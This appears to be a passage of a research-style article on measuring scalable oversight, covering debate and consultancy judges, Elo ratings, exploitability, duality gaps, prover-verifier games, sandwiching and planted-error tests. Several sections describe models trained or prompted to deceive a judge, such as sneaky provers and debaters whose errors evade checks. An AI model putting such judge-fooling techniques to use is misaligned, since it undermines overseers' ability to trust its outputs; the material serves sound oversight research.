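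One anchor is rarely enough, because once debaters beat it 97% of the time, there is little room to measure further progress. A rise from 97% to 99% represents almost 200 rating points, but it can be hard to detect with a few hundred debates. Using anchors of several strengths avoids this problem. Anchors work better for measurement than as training partners, though. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training against a frozen critic was no better than training without one.

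A single anchor fixes the zero point of the ratings but doesn't correct for a changing judge. Claude 2.1 without help had a rating of zero with all of Khan and colleagues' judges, yet the gaps between ratings still differed from judge to judge. A second anchor could correct for a judge that stretches all gaps by the same factor, but not for one that changes the order of the ratings.

### When one number is not enough

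Elo assumes that strength adds up along a single scale, so if B beats A and C beats B, C should beat A by even more. Specifically, the odds multiply. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Claude 2.1 with best-of-16 beat the best-of-4 version 55.6% of the time (odds of 1.25 to 1), and the best-of-4 version beat a two-critique version 58.7% of the time (1.42 to 1). The product is 1.78 to 1, so the best-of-16 version should have beaten the two-critique version 64.0% of the time. It won 63.1% of the time.

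This calculation can fail badly. Balduzzi and colleagues examined eight programs that play the board game Go, seven of them versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo. One version relied on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another on a policy network, which suggests moves. The eighth program was Zen. Three of them formed a cycle:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per player |
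|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The better predictions come from a method called multidimensional Elo, which gives each player two further numbers, a and b, along with its rating r. The probability that player 1 beats player 2 is then

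P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = r₁ − r₂ + a₁b₂ − b₁a₂.

The last two terms let a player be strong against one opponent and weak against another with the same rating. Elo gives rock, paper and scissors the same rating, so it predicts that every match is even. The extra numbers can place them at equal distances around a circle, so that each one beats the next. A model with more numbers will usually fit the same results more closely, so researchers should check its predictions on matches left out of the fit.

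*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that real games tend to have both a cyclic part and a transitive part, in which stronger players beat weaker ones. Elo works well when the transitive part is large. Before relying on ratings for a co-trained run, researchers can check that the transitive part is large by multiplying the odds for several sets of three checkpoints, including some that are far apart.

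When a game is partly cyclic, ratings also depend on which players take part. In a tournament between rock, paper and scissors, each wins half its matches. If a second copy of scissors joins, rock wins two matches out of three and paper only one. A run that has levelled off produces many almost identical late checkpoints, which can distort the ratings in the same way. Balduzzi and colleagues propose fixing this with Nash averaging, which scores every player against a mixture of players. The mixture is the best strategy in a game where two people each choose a player to enter. Extra copies don't change the ratings, because they share the weight that the original would have had.

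### Do better debaters make the judge more accurate?

Khan and colleagues used ratings to test a central hope for debate, that more skilful debaters help the judge find the truth. They had each debater from their tournament argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Accuracy was about 76% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the best-of-16 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the debaters, compared with 48% when the judge saw no arguments.

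To explain this, they calculated separate ratings for each debater when it had the right answer and when it had the wrong one. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants improved most at defending wrong answers, so the judge became less accurate.

These results come from 2023 models and compare different models with different amounts of help, not stages of one training run. Arnesen and colleagues also point out that the trend is unclear among the strongest debaters. Their own experiment partly addressed these limits by training a single debater. Its expected win rate against an average checkpoint rose from 31% to 67%, while judge accuracy rose by the four points mentioned earlier. By the end of training, its speeches contained almost twice as many quoted words, which probably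 helped a judge that couldn't read the story. Rebuttals seem to have mattered less, because the judge was just as accurate when each debater gave only one speech.

Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge once and then froze it, so their experiment can't show whether the same relationship holds when the judge learns alongside the debaters. The judge did so in the Claude 2 experiment, where Radhakrishnan saw no strong effect of debater strength on accuracy.

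### Winning and being right

Win rates and ratings don't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose a late debater meets an early one on 100 questions. They argue each question twice, so that each of them defends the correct answer once. The late debater wins 140 of the 200 debates, a win rate of 70% and a lead of about 147 rating points. This result is compatible with very different levels of judge accuracy:

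| Late debater's wins when it is right | Late debater's wins when it is wrong | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 70% | 70% |
| 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70% | 50% |
| 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 70% | 40% |

If c is its win rate when it is right and f its win rate when it is wrong, then

win rate = (c + f) / 2 and judge accuracy = (c + 1 − f) / 2.

Raising c increases both the win rate and accuracy, but raising f increases the win rate and lowers accuracy. In the first row, the late debater wins mostly when it defends the right answer. In the last row, it is better at defending wrong answers than right ones. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the correct answers.

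A debater can also raise its rating in ways that have little to do with the truth. When Khan and colleagues asked debaters to write 100, 200 or 300 words, ratings rose with length. They then imposed strict word limits so that debaters could not raise their ratings by writing more.

Judge accuracy without ratings can mislead too. Khan and colleagues found that models often concede when they have to defend a wrong answer. If a debater always conceded in that position, the judge could be right in every debate, but the method would fail as soon as a debater stopped conceding. The debater's rating would reveal the problem, because the debater would lose half its debates by conceding. Khan and colleagues therefore advise using ratings, not judge accuracy, to improve debaters.

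Cross-play is therefore worth running on questions with known answers. For each pairing of proposer and critic checkpoints, researchers can grade the proposer's answers and record separately how often the critic defeats correct answers and how often it defeats wrong ones. This needs no extra debates or verdicts. A critic that has learned to find real errors defeats more of the wrong answers without defeating more of the correct ones, while one that has only become more aggressive may defeat more of both.

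## Training new opponents against a saved judge

Cross-play tests a judge only against debaters that the run happened to produce. If none of them found a particular weakness, no pairing of saved players will reveal it. A stronger test is to freeze a saved judge, train a new opponent against it, and record how the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers changes as the opponent learns. To find out whether a run improved the judge, researchers do this for an early and a late checkpoint:

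1. Choose one starting model for all the new opponents, preferably one that neither judge helped to train.
2. Train an opponent against each frozen judge, with the same reward, questions and number of steps.
3. At fixed intervals, measure judge accuracy on questions that neither the judges nor the opponents trained on.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, which set the random choices made during training.

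The result is a curve for each judge. These invented numbers show why the whole curve matters:

| Opponent's training steps | Early judge | Late judge from run A | Late judge from run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 78% | 78% |
| 500 | 62% | 75% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 54% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 66% | 45% |

Both late judges start eight points ahead of the early one. The judge from run A stays ahead as the new opponents train. The judge from run B loses its lead within 1,000 steps and ends up easier to defeat than the early judge, which suggests that it had mostly adapted to its own debaters.

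### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory, the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent is called a best response. Against someone who always plays rock, the best response is paper. Paper is also the best response to someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, because it wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. If a win scores one point and a loss scores minus one, paper averages 0.25 points per round against this opponent.

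This yields a measure of weakness that does not depend on which opponents happen to be available. If v* is the average result that perfect play guarantees, and v(π, b(π)) is the result of strategy π against its best response b(π), the shortfall is

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)).

Perfect play in rock-paper-scissors guarantees an average score of 0, so the player who favours rock has a shortfall of 0.25. Exploitability is the average shortfall of the two players. A perfect opponent, which chooses each move a third of the time, would only break even against the player who favours rock, so it would not reveal the weakness.

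Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) also found this in *Approximate Exploitability*, using Leduc poker, a small card game. Against a much weaker program, a nearly perfect one won only 30% of what a best response could have won. Strong debaters from a training run could likewise fail to expose most of a judge's weaknesses.

For a judge, the corresponding quantity is its accuracy against the worst possible opponent:

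worst case for judge i = the minimum of A(i, D) over all opponents D,

where A(i, D) is its accuracy when it faces D. An opponent rewarded only for persuading the judge will not necessarily find this minimum, because it may do well by defending correct answers. To search for the worst case directly, researchers can reward it only for winning with wrong answers, which requires known answers during its training. In a debate, the result also depends on whoever defends the correct answer, so that player should be equally strong in the tests of both judges.

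### Why the measured weakness is a lower bound

Nobody can test a player against every opponent, so Timbers and colleagues fixed the player and trained a new opponent to approximate the best response to it. With one player fixed, training the other is an ordinary single-player learning problem. The true best response would win at least as much as the trained opponent, so the measured weakness is a lower bound on the fixed player's true weakness. For the same reason, a judge's accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy.

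The bound can be loose. In a simplified form of two-player Texas hold'em, they tried to exploit three very simple strategies whose weaknesses they could calculate exactly. They compared their learned opponent with an older method, local best response, which looks a short way ahead using a rule written for poker:

| Strategy under test | Share of the weakness found by the learned opponent | Share found by the older method |
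|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always call | 69% | 99.1% |
| Play at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Neither method was always better, so it makes sense to attack a judge in several ways and keep the lowest accuracy. That figure is still only an upper bound on the judge's true minimum accuracy, so comparing two judges by it can mislead. If new opponents reduce an early judge to 60% and a late one to 68%, the late judge looks better, but the true minimums might be 58% and 50%.

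How hard a weakness is to find matters too. Timbers and colleagues point out that, by the formula, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs. When they attacked a Go program that could search further ahead before each move, the new opponent took significantly longer to find a winning strategy. It always found one eventually, so the final scores alone would not have shown this difference.

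Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) ran the full test in *Beyond Reasoning* on a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. They trained the program by self-play, saved checkpoints, and trained new opponents against each checkpoint for a million steps. In the three-player game, the new opponents earned about 1.0 points per round against a checkpoint from very early in training, and about 0.25 against later checkpoints. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 points per round. The program had become much harder to exploit, but new opponents could still exploit it.

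They also checked whether a larger opponent would do better, but one with layers four times as large did not. In the two-player game, the program won 60% of hands against GPT-4.1, 55% against OpenAI's o3 and 48% against expert human players, but only 44% against an opponent trained to beat it. The human result comes from 100 hands, so the difference between 48% and 44% may not be real. Still, the trained opponent, a small network, was much harder to beat than either language model.

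### The duality gap

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has its own version of a co-trained judge. One network, the generator, produces artificial data such as images, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. Both train at once, so their losses oscillate and give little indication of whether the generator is improving. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed using the duality gap instead. If M(u, v) is the discriminator's score when generator u faces discriminator v, the gap is

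DG(u, v) = max over v′ of M(u, v′) − min over u′ of M(u′, v).

The gap is the score of the best new discriminator against the saved generator, minus the score of the saved discriminator against the new generator that is hardest for it. The gap is never negative, and it is zero only when neither player could gain by changing its strategy alone.

Suppose the debaters' aim were to lower the judge's accuracy. The current judge is right in 75% of current debates, a newly trained judge would be right in 80% of them, and newly trained debaters would reduce the current judge's accuracy to 60%. The gap is 80 − 60 = 20 points. Five of those points are the accuracy a new judge could gain against the current debaters, and the other 15 are the accuracy the current judge could lose against new debaters.

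It is better to report these parts separately. For one unstable type of GAN, Grnarova and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between the duality gap and a standard measure of image quality. The gap's first term alone, which tests only the generator, had a correlation of 0.88 with that measure. They suspect that the generator was improving while the discriminator got worse. A single number for a debate run could similarly hide a decline in the judge.

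The duality gap can also show that training has settled on a bad outcome. In one experiment, the generator learned to draw only one of the ten digits and then stopped changing. The gap levelled off too, but well above zero.

*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that finding the exact gap is NP-hard, so in practice researchers train the new players for a fixed number of steps. Grnarova and colleagues used three separate parts of their data to train the original networks, train the new opponents, and measure the result. They also tried choosing the most damaging opponent from saved snapshots, which takes less computation than training new ones. This worked better when the snapshots came from both before and after the checkpoint under test.

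### Turning up the pressure with a quantilizer

The simplest way to get a difficult opponent is to ask a language model to deceive the judge. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers. It accepted 18 when the instructions also described the judge as a smaller model and told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence. According to the paper, these rates don't estimate how often an adaptive opponent would succeed. They are starting points for measuring how the success rate changes as an opponent trains against the judge.

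The 2026 image experiments, in which a judge sees four of an image's 36 cells, include one that covers the whole range of pressure. The judge was a classifier trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen. The players were quantilizers, which rank their options from best to worst and choose at random among the top k. A quantilizer always takes the best option when k = 1 and chooses at random from all the options when k equals the number of options.

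A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1% of its options can't pick any of them more than 100 times as often as a random player would. Its average harm, however measured, is therefore at most 100 times that of the random player.

There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36. For each class, the consultant ranked all these selections by how strongly each would convince the judge. It then named the class with the highest average score over its top k selections and showed the judge one of those selections, picked at random. In debate, both players chose their cells this way with the same k, and the critic tried to lower the judge's confidence in the proposer's class. The researchers calculated every average exactly, over 10,000 test images per dataset.

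They used three datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs), each in an original and an altered version. The altered version removes differences in the average and spread of the pixels between classes, so simple statistics no longer give the class away. Answer accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | Random play, either method | Consultancy at full strength | Four-turn debate at full strength |
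|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, altered | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, altered | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

Consultancy's answer accuracy fell almost steadily as optimisation pressure increased, by between 3.1 and 22.8 points. Debate's accuracy stayed nearly flat, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level. At its best level of pressure, debate was at most 2.9 points above random play. With this frozen judge, debate mostly prevented the loss of accuracy that optimisation caused in consultancy, but did little to raise accuracy.

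In consultancy, judge accuracy instead rose and then fell on five of the six datasets, peaking between 78% and 95% of the way to full strength. On the altered digits, it climbed from 58.0% to 79.5%, then dropped to 72.0%. A researcher who tested only the start and end points would have concluded that optimising the consultant made the judge more accurate, and missed the decline.

The starting accuracy is unusually high in this setting. A player that averages the judge's predictions over every possible selection of cells already names the right class most of the time on the digit and clothing datasets. Random passages from a book would help much less with answering a question about it, so debate would have more room to improve on random play in that task.

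### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Exact calculation is impossible with language models, and a full training run against every judge checkpoint takes a lot of compute. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used best-of-N sampling instead. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open-weight model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

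A single pool of solutions is enough to calculate results for many levels of pressure. If researchers rank N solutions by the judge's score, with rank N the highest, the probability that best-of-n selects the solution with rank r is

P(r) = (r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, 18% when n = 10 and 33% when n = 20. The same formula with the ranking reversed gives the choices of a critic that wants the lowest score. Arcadia Alignment first worked out the critic's choice for each solution, then ranked the solutions by how well they scored against it.

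The experiments covered 28 questions in programming, grid puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. On the ten programming questions, selecting solutions without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic removed the decline in accuracy on the programming questions, but choosing the strongest critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference in any of the three areas.

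This is weak evidence that training the critic is unnecessary. There were few questions, and stronger selection makes the estimates noisier because they depend on fewer critiques. The researchers could not rule out a small benefit. Stronger selection did help on five of the programming questions, because the best critiques contained working counterexamples.

Best-of-N also can't build up a new skill. If a successful trick appears in one solution out of 1,000, a pool of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing it. Reinforcement learning that sampled the trick once could train the model to use it often, including on other questions. Arcadia Alignment therefore describes good results with best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

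The frozen judges in these tests were not checkpoints of a single training run, but the method would suit comparing checkpoints because every judge could score the same pool of arguments. Writing the pool cost about $500 per question and judging it cost about $3, so testing ten checkpoints would cost roughly $530 per question, compared with about $5,000 if each checkpoint had its own pool.

### Prover-verifier games

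Earlier work made new opponents part of the training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics. A small "verifier" (the judge) scores solutions written by a larger "prover" (the proposer). The prover earns rewards for convincing the judge with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect ones in its sneaky role.

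In each round of training, the researchers trained the judge on a balanced mixture of correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. They then froze the judge and trained a prover against it. Both models restarted from their original parameters each round, so only the mixture of solutions changed. The number of steps before the prover succeeded in its sneaky role was a measure of the judge's strength.

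That number increased over the rounds. But a single model played both roles, so training for the helpful role might have limited its performance in the sneaky one. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate, purely adversarial provers against the judges from five rounds. They used three rewards and trained for at most 8,000 steps. One reward was the judge's score alone, and the other two also depended on whether the solution was wrong.

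The attacks generally took longer against judges from later rounds, but the results depended on the judge's size:

| Judge's pretraining compute, relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the first round |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the last of the five rounds |
| Equal | The judge did not become more robust over the rounds |

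The gains also depended on the reward in the main training. When that reward prioritized correctness (or incorrectness, for the sneaky role) over persuasion, the sneaky role needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1, and the number did not start to rise until round 5.

For the judge with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute, the researchers chose how much to use from each earlier round partly by checking whether robustness increased, which may have made the progress look more reliable than it was. A gain at that size with the main reward is therefore less surprising than a gain at another size. The researchers also describe their test attacks as "far from complete".

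Kirchner and colleagues also reported that later judges were better at picking a correct solution from a pool in which half were correct. This is weaker evidence about the judge, because each judge chose among solutions written by the prover from its own round. Clearer solutions could therefore explain the improvement.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) kept the restarts but split the prover's work between a model that solved the problem and one that rewrote the solution to make it easier for the judge to check. This kept answer accuracy at 56.9%, close to the solver's 57.0%, compared with 22.3% for the paper's version of the older method. The sneaky rewriter needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. This hints that the judge improved, but two rounds with small models are not enough to show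 a trend.

Research on human feedback suggests that such gains may level off. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) repeatedly retrained a reward model, optimised a language model against each new version, and judged the results with a gold model. Overoptimisation did less harm with each round, but the improvements began to plateau after three rounds. Restarting the language model from its original parameters each round was the most robust choice. The plateau is consistent with the work of Gao and colleagues, who expected the benefit their formula predicts from retraining to hold only up to some number of rounds.

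### Equal budgets and repeated runs

Comparing judges attacked with unequal effort can reverse the result. Grnarova and colleagues estimated the duality gap of five GANs after training the new opponents for 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 steps. Two of the GANs had failed badly:

| | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failed GAN | 10.02 | 11.3 | 12.23 | 12.3 |
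| Second failed GAN | 10.84 | 12.37 | 13.25 | 13.7 |

The second GAN has the larger gap at every number of steps, so it is worse. But it would have looked better, at 10.84 compared with 11.3, if its opponents had trained for 500 steps and the first GAN's for 1,000. All five GANs kept the same ranking whenever their opponents trained for the same number of steps.

The image experiments have a similar problem. On the original digits, a co-trained judge that could not see the consultant's answer was 95.8% accurate in consultancy, compared with 90.4% for the frozen judge at full pressure. Training may not explain all of the difference, because the co-trained judge's consultant considered only 1,296 selections of cells per image, while the frozen judge's considered all 58,905. To measure how much training helped, researchers would have to run the same search against both judges.

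Training opponents for the same number of steps against an early and a late judge does not always make the comparison fair. If researchers tune the learning rate on the early judge and reuse it for the late one, the late judge may look stronger only because that rate works less well for training opponents against it. They should put the same effort into tuning for each judge. The opponents' starting point also matters. To save time, Grnarova and colleagues started each new opponent from the one that the saved player was already facing. With judges, this would start the attack on the early judge from a less trained debater than the attack on the late judge.

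Training runs vary by chance, and researchers looking for the worst case will report the most damaging run. The more runs they make, the worse that result tends to be. If judge accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of three points, the lowest of five runs will be about 3.5 points below the average, so a judge attacked five times would look that much weaker than an equally good judge attacked once. Every judge should face the same number of runs, and researchers should pick the worst run on one set of questions and report its result on another.

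### When the search finds nothing

Timbers and colleagues also attacked checkpoints of a chess program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The new opponent learned to beat the checkpoint from 50,000 training updates, but not those from 100,000 or more. The researchers think this large apparent gain in robustness arose because the new opponent never won a game at the start and so had no successes to learn from. Better opponents almost certainly existed, because the program could not beat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess engine.

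Repeating the search did not expose the problem, because three separate runs gave similar results, presumably because they all lacked early wins. Running more seeds reduces the risk of being misled by bad luck but does not correct a flaw in the method. Bad luck is also hard to rule out with only a few runs, since an attack that works 45% of the time will fail five times in a row about 5% of the time.

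A judge could keep a new debater from learning by rejecting all its early attempts to defend wrong answers. Using the judge's confidence as the reward, instead of its final verdict, would help because the debater could then learn from small improvements. Researchers can also start some attacks from debaters that have already beaten an earlier judge, as long as they do so for every judge they compare.

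The same attack is also worth running on a judge with a known weakness. If the attack can't find that weakness within its step limit, its failure against another judge is very little evidence that the other judge is sound. If it can, researchers have some reason to trust a negative result, but only for weaknesses about as easy to find. When an attack fails within a limit of 8,000 steps, for example, researchers should report the number of steps needed as "more than 8,000", not as 8,000.

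## Measuring where the true answers are unknown

Most of the tests described so far need an answer key for at least some questions, but oversight matters most on tasks without one, such as open-ended research. Researchers can't score a judge directly on those tasks. They can use several substitutes, each of which rests on an assumption they can at least partly check.

### Sandwiching

One approach uses a task that experts can do and hides their answers from everyone who trains or runs the oversight method. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, called this sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between those of a less capable and a more capable group of people. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't code try to train a coding model to the standard that expert software engineers would reach. In another, people who barely know French try to train a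 model to translate between English and French.

In a comment under *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra agreed that the experts should play no part in the training and that none of their data should be used in it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe this separation as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work until they are convinced that the model performs well. In the outer loop, the experts grade the result, and the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because a truly unsupervised task would have no outer loop.

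Bowman and colleagues tested a simple version in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. They used exam questions from MMLU, which covers many specialist subjects, and reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY with a limit of five minutes, too short to read the story. These were the average accuracies:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
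| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed 55% of the gap between their own accuracy and the experts' on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. But they were badly overconfident, which the researchers could detect only because they had an answer key. When they pooled the participants' answers, the combined confidence reached its maximum of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct.

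The experiment departed from the full design in ways that made success easier. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. The researchers also excluded one of the five participants in each group for doing too well without help. This was necessary to keep the model "sandwiched", but it may have removed people the model would not have helped.

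*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies that followed this work, with less encouraging results. They compared structured forms of assistance with simply consulting the model, and neither found an overall advantage for the structured assistance. Participants in the second study were more committed and could check the model's claims on the internet.

With a co-trained judge, sandwiching requires that no expert answers reach the judge during training. This is harder than it looks because some expert knowledge enters the design every time the researchers change the method in response to the experts' grades, just as a held-out set becomes less useful each time it is reused. Running the final version once on a subject that played no part in its development would show how much this affects the results.

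Sandwiching also assumes that non-experts supervising a model today are in a similar position to experts supervising a model that surpasses everyone. Cotra suggests checking this by repeating the exercise in several domains, with people at several levels of ability. If the same tools work each time, Cotra sees no particular reason for them to fail once a model becomes slightly better than the best humans. That argument is fairly convincing for a small step beyond human ability, but much less so for a large one.

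Some tasks have no experts whose verdict everyone would accept. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a task that is closer to these than multiple-choice questions are. A non-expert user guides a model in writing software requirements, and an expert who took no part then evaluates how well the document reflects what the user wanted.

### Freezing the judge and changing the task

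A judge that learns from correct answers needs to get them from somewhere, and sandwiching rules out the experts. Radhakrishnan's proposal in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* is to get them from other tasks:

1. Choose several tasks with reliable answers, and train the debaters and the judge on them together.
2. Check that the judge improves on held-out questions from those tasks.
3. Freeze the judge and move to a new task, whose answers the researchers know but use only for measurement.
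4. Train debaters on the new task by self-play, and see whether the judge becomes more accurate as they improve.

Freezing the judge keeps the fourth step within a single row of the accuracy table, so the scores are comparable again. The judge never sees a true answer from the new task, so its score there indicates how it might do on a task whose true answers are unknown.

Radhakrishnan suggested that the debaters on the new task should probably not share parameters with the earlier ones. New debaters haven't adapted to this judge, so the test is harder to pass through familiarity.

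A single run of this kind doesn't show whether co-training improved the judge. For that, researchers would have to repeat the last step with a frozen copy of the judge from before the first step. These invented numbers show what they might find:

| Frozen judge | Accuracy on the new task before debater training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 62% | 64% |
| Judge trained on the earlier tasks | 66% | 75% |

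The trained judge starts four points ahead and finishes eleven ahead, so its training carried over to the new task and let it benefit more from better debaters. If its accuracy had fallen from 66% to 58%, the new debaters would have found weaknesses that remained after training on the earlier tasks.

Radhakrishnan couldn't run the experiment in 2023 for lack of suitable tasks. A complete run since then is hard to find, but some experiments cover parts of it. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the frozen judge became four points more accurate even though it had never learned from those debaters' transcripts, but the questions were still about short stories, so the task was not new. Singh, Xu and colleagues changed the answers instead, and their judges lost 0.9 to 6.2 points when they moved from weaker models' math solutions to stronger models'. A full test would also change the subject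 and train debaters to persuade the judge, so the losses could easily be larger.

### Planted errors

Researchers can also insert a known mistake into a piece of work and check whether the judge detects it. They don't need to know whether the rest of the work is correct, so they can use the same altered documents to compare successive judge checkpoints even on tasks with no answer key.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives examples of alterations to research papers. One changes a speed-up of 2.25 times to 2.5 times in the abstract but leaves the correct figure in the results. Another replaces a statement that the training and test data don't overlap with one that they are the same.

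The number of errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on which errors the researchers plant and how they count catches. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven AI systems caught 71, and all eleven together caught 93. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers with one error each, and the best AI reviewer caught 27% of them. It counted an error as caught only if the final review mentioned it, and the reviewer sometimes noted an error in its working log but left it out of the review.

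Litvak's first errors were too easy, and current models found nearly all of them. In the harder set, some errors were made by deleting information, such as the sentence explaining how the authors calculated their main measure. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found a similar pattern in chains of reasoning, where models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions.

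A high catch rate can simply mean that the judge objects to everything. Litvak did not measure false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* did, for three sets of instructions to the same kind of judge, which makes it possible to calculate Youden's J:

| Instructions | Omissions caught | Sound reasoning wrongly flagged | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.11 |
| With a list of error types | 79% | 20% | 0.59 |
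| Aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% | 0.40 |

The third judge catches the most omissions but is worse than the second at telling flawed reasoning from sound. On a task without an answer key, researchers can give the judge the original and altered versions of each piece of work in separate sessions and compare how often it accepts each. The original may contain natural errors, but the altered version contains them too.

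Checking why the judge objected also helps. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve models on hardware designs written as code. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the real fault in only 41% of them. In a debate, researchers could likewise check whether the flaw that the critic names and the judge accepts is the real one.

#### Why a trained debater's errors are harder to catch

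Mahmud also compared planted errors with real ones. For 42 designs, he had a correct version, a version with a single planted change, and a version with a real mistake made by a language model. The twelve reviewer models missed the planted error in 9 of 504 reviews (1.8%) and the real one in 28 of 504 (5.6%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both tests, so general strictness doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that a planted error changes one visible symbol, while a language model's own mistake is in code that it wrote to look right.

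Errors planted by language models can be even clumsier. According to *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a model asked to insert errors often wrote in the text that it was making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

A trained debater's errors should be harder to catch than natural ones, because training selects for errors that this particular judge misses. Suppose a judge catches 90% of planted errors. If the debater tries ten different errors, and the judge has an independent 90% chance of catching each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Reinforcement learning would then make any error that got through more common. The debater can also adjust the rest of its argument to fit the error, whereas a planted change often contradicts something elsewhere in the document.

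A judge therefore probably catches a smaller share of a debater's errors than of planted ones. Researchers can measure this gap on tasks with known answers by comparing the judge's catch rates for planted errors and debaters' errors at several points in training. If the judge misses debaters' errors three times as often as planted ones early in training and ten times as often late in training, a rising catch rate for planted errors would be poor evidence of progress on tasks without known answers.

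### A small sample of expert labels

Experts can often judge a few hundred answers, but not the many thousands that a training run produces. Checking only a random sample gives an unbiased but imprecise estimate. The judge can score every answer, but its verdicts may be biased. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines the experts' verdicts on the sample with the judge's verdicts on all the answers.

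Suppose that researchers want to know how many of a proposer's answers are correct. The judge has given verdicts on 10,000 answers and accepted 83% of them. Experts check a separate random sample of 200, which the judge has also marked:

| | Experts find it correct | Experts find it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 150 | 12 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 34 |

In the sample, the judge accepted 162 answers (81%), but only 154 (77%) were correct, so it overstated accuracy by four points. Subtracting those four points from the judge's figure of 83% for the large set gives an estimate of 79%.

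To find the margin of error, let f be 1 if the judge accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it, and let Y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. With n expert labels and N other answers, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N).

The judge was wrong on 16 of the 200 answers, so Var(f − Y) is 0.08 − 0.04² = 0.0784, and the combined estimate has a margin of about 3.9 points. The experts' labels alone would give 77% with a margin of 5.8 points, and matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 440 expert labels.

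This advantage shrinks as the proposer improves. Suppose that 95% of the proposer's answers are correct and the judge is still wrong on 8% of all answers, rejecting correct answers in 6% of cases and accepting wrong ones in 2%. The formula now gives a margin of 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the experts' labels alone, so using the judge in this way makes the estimate less precise.

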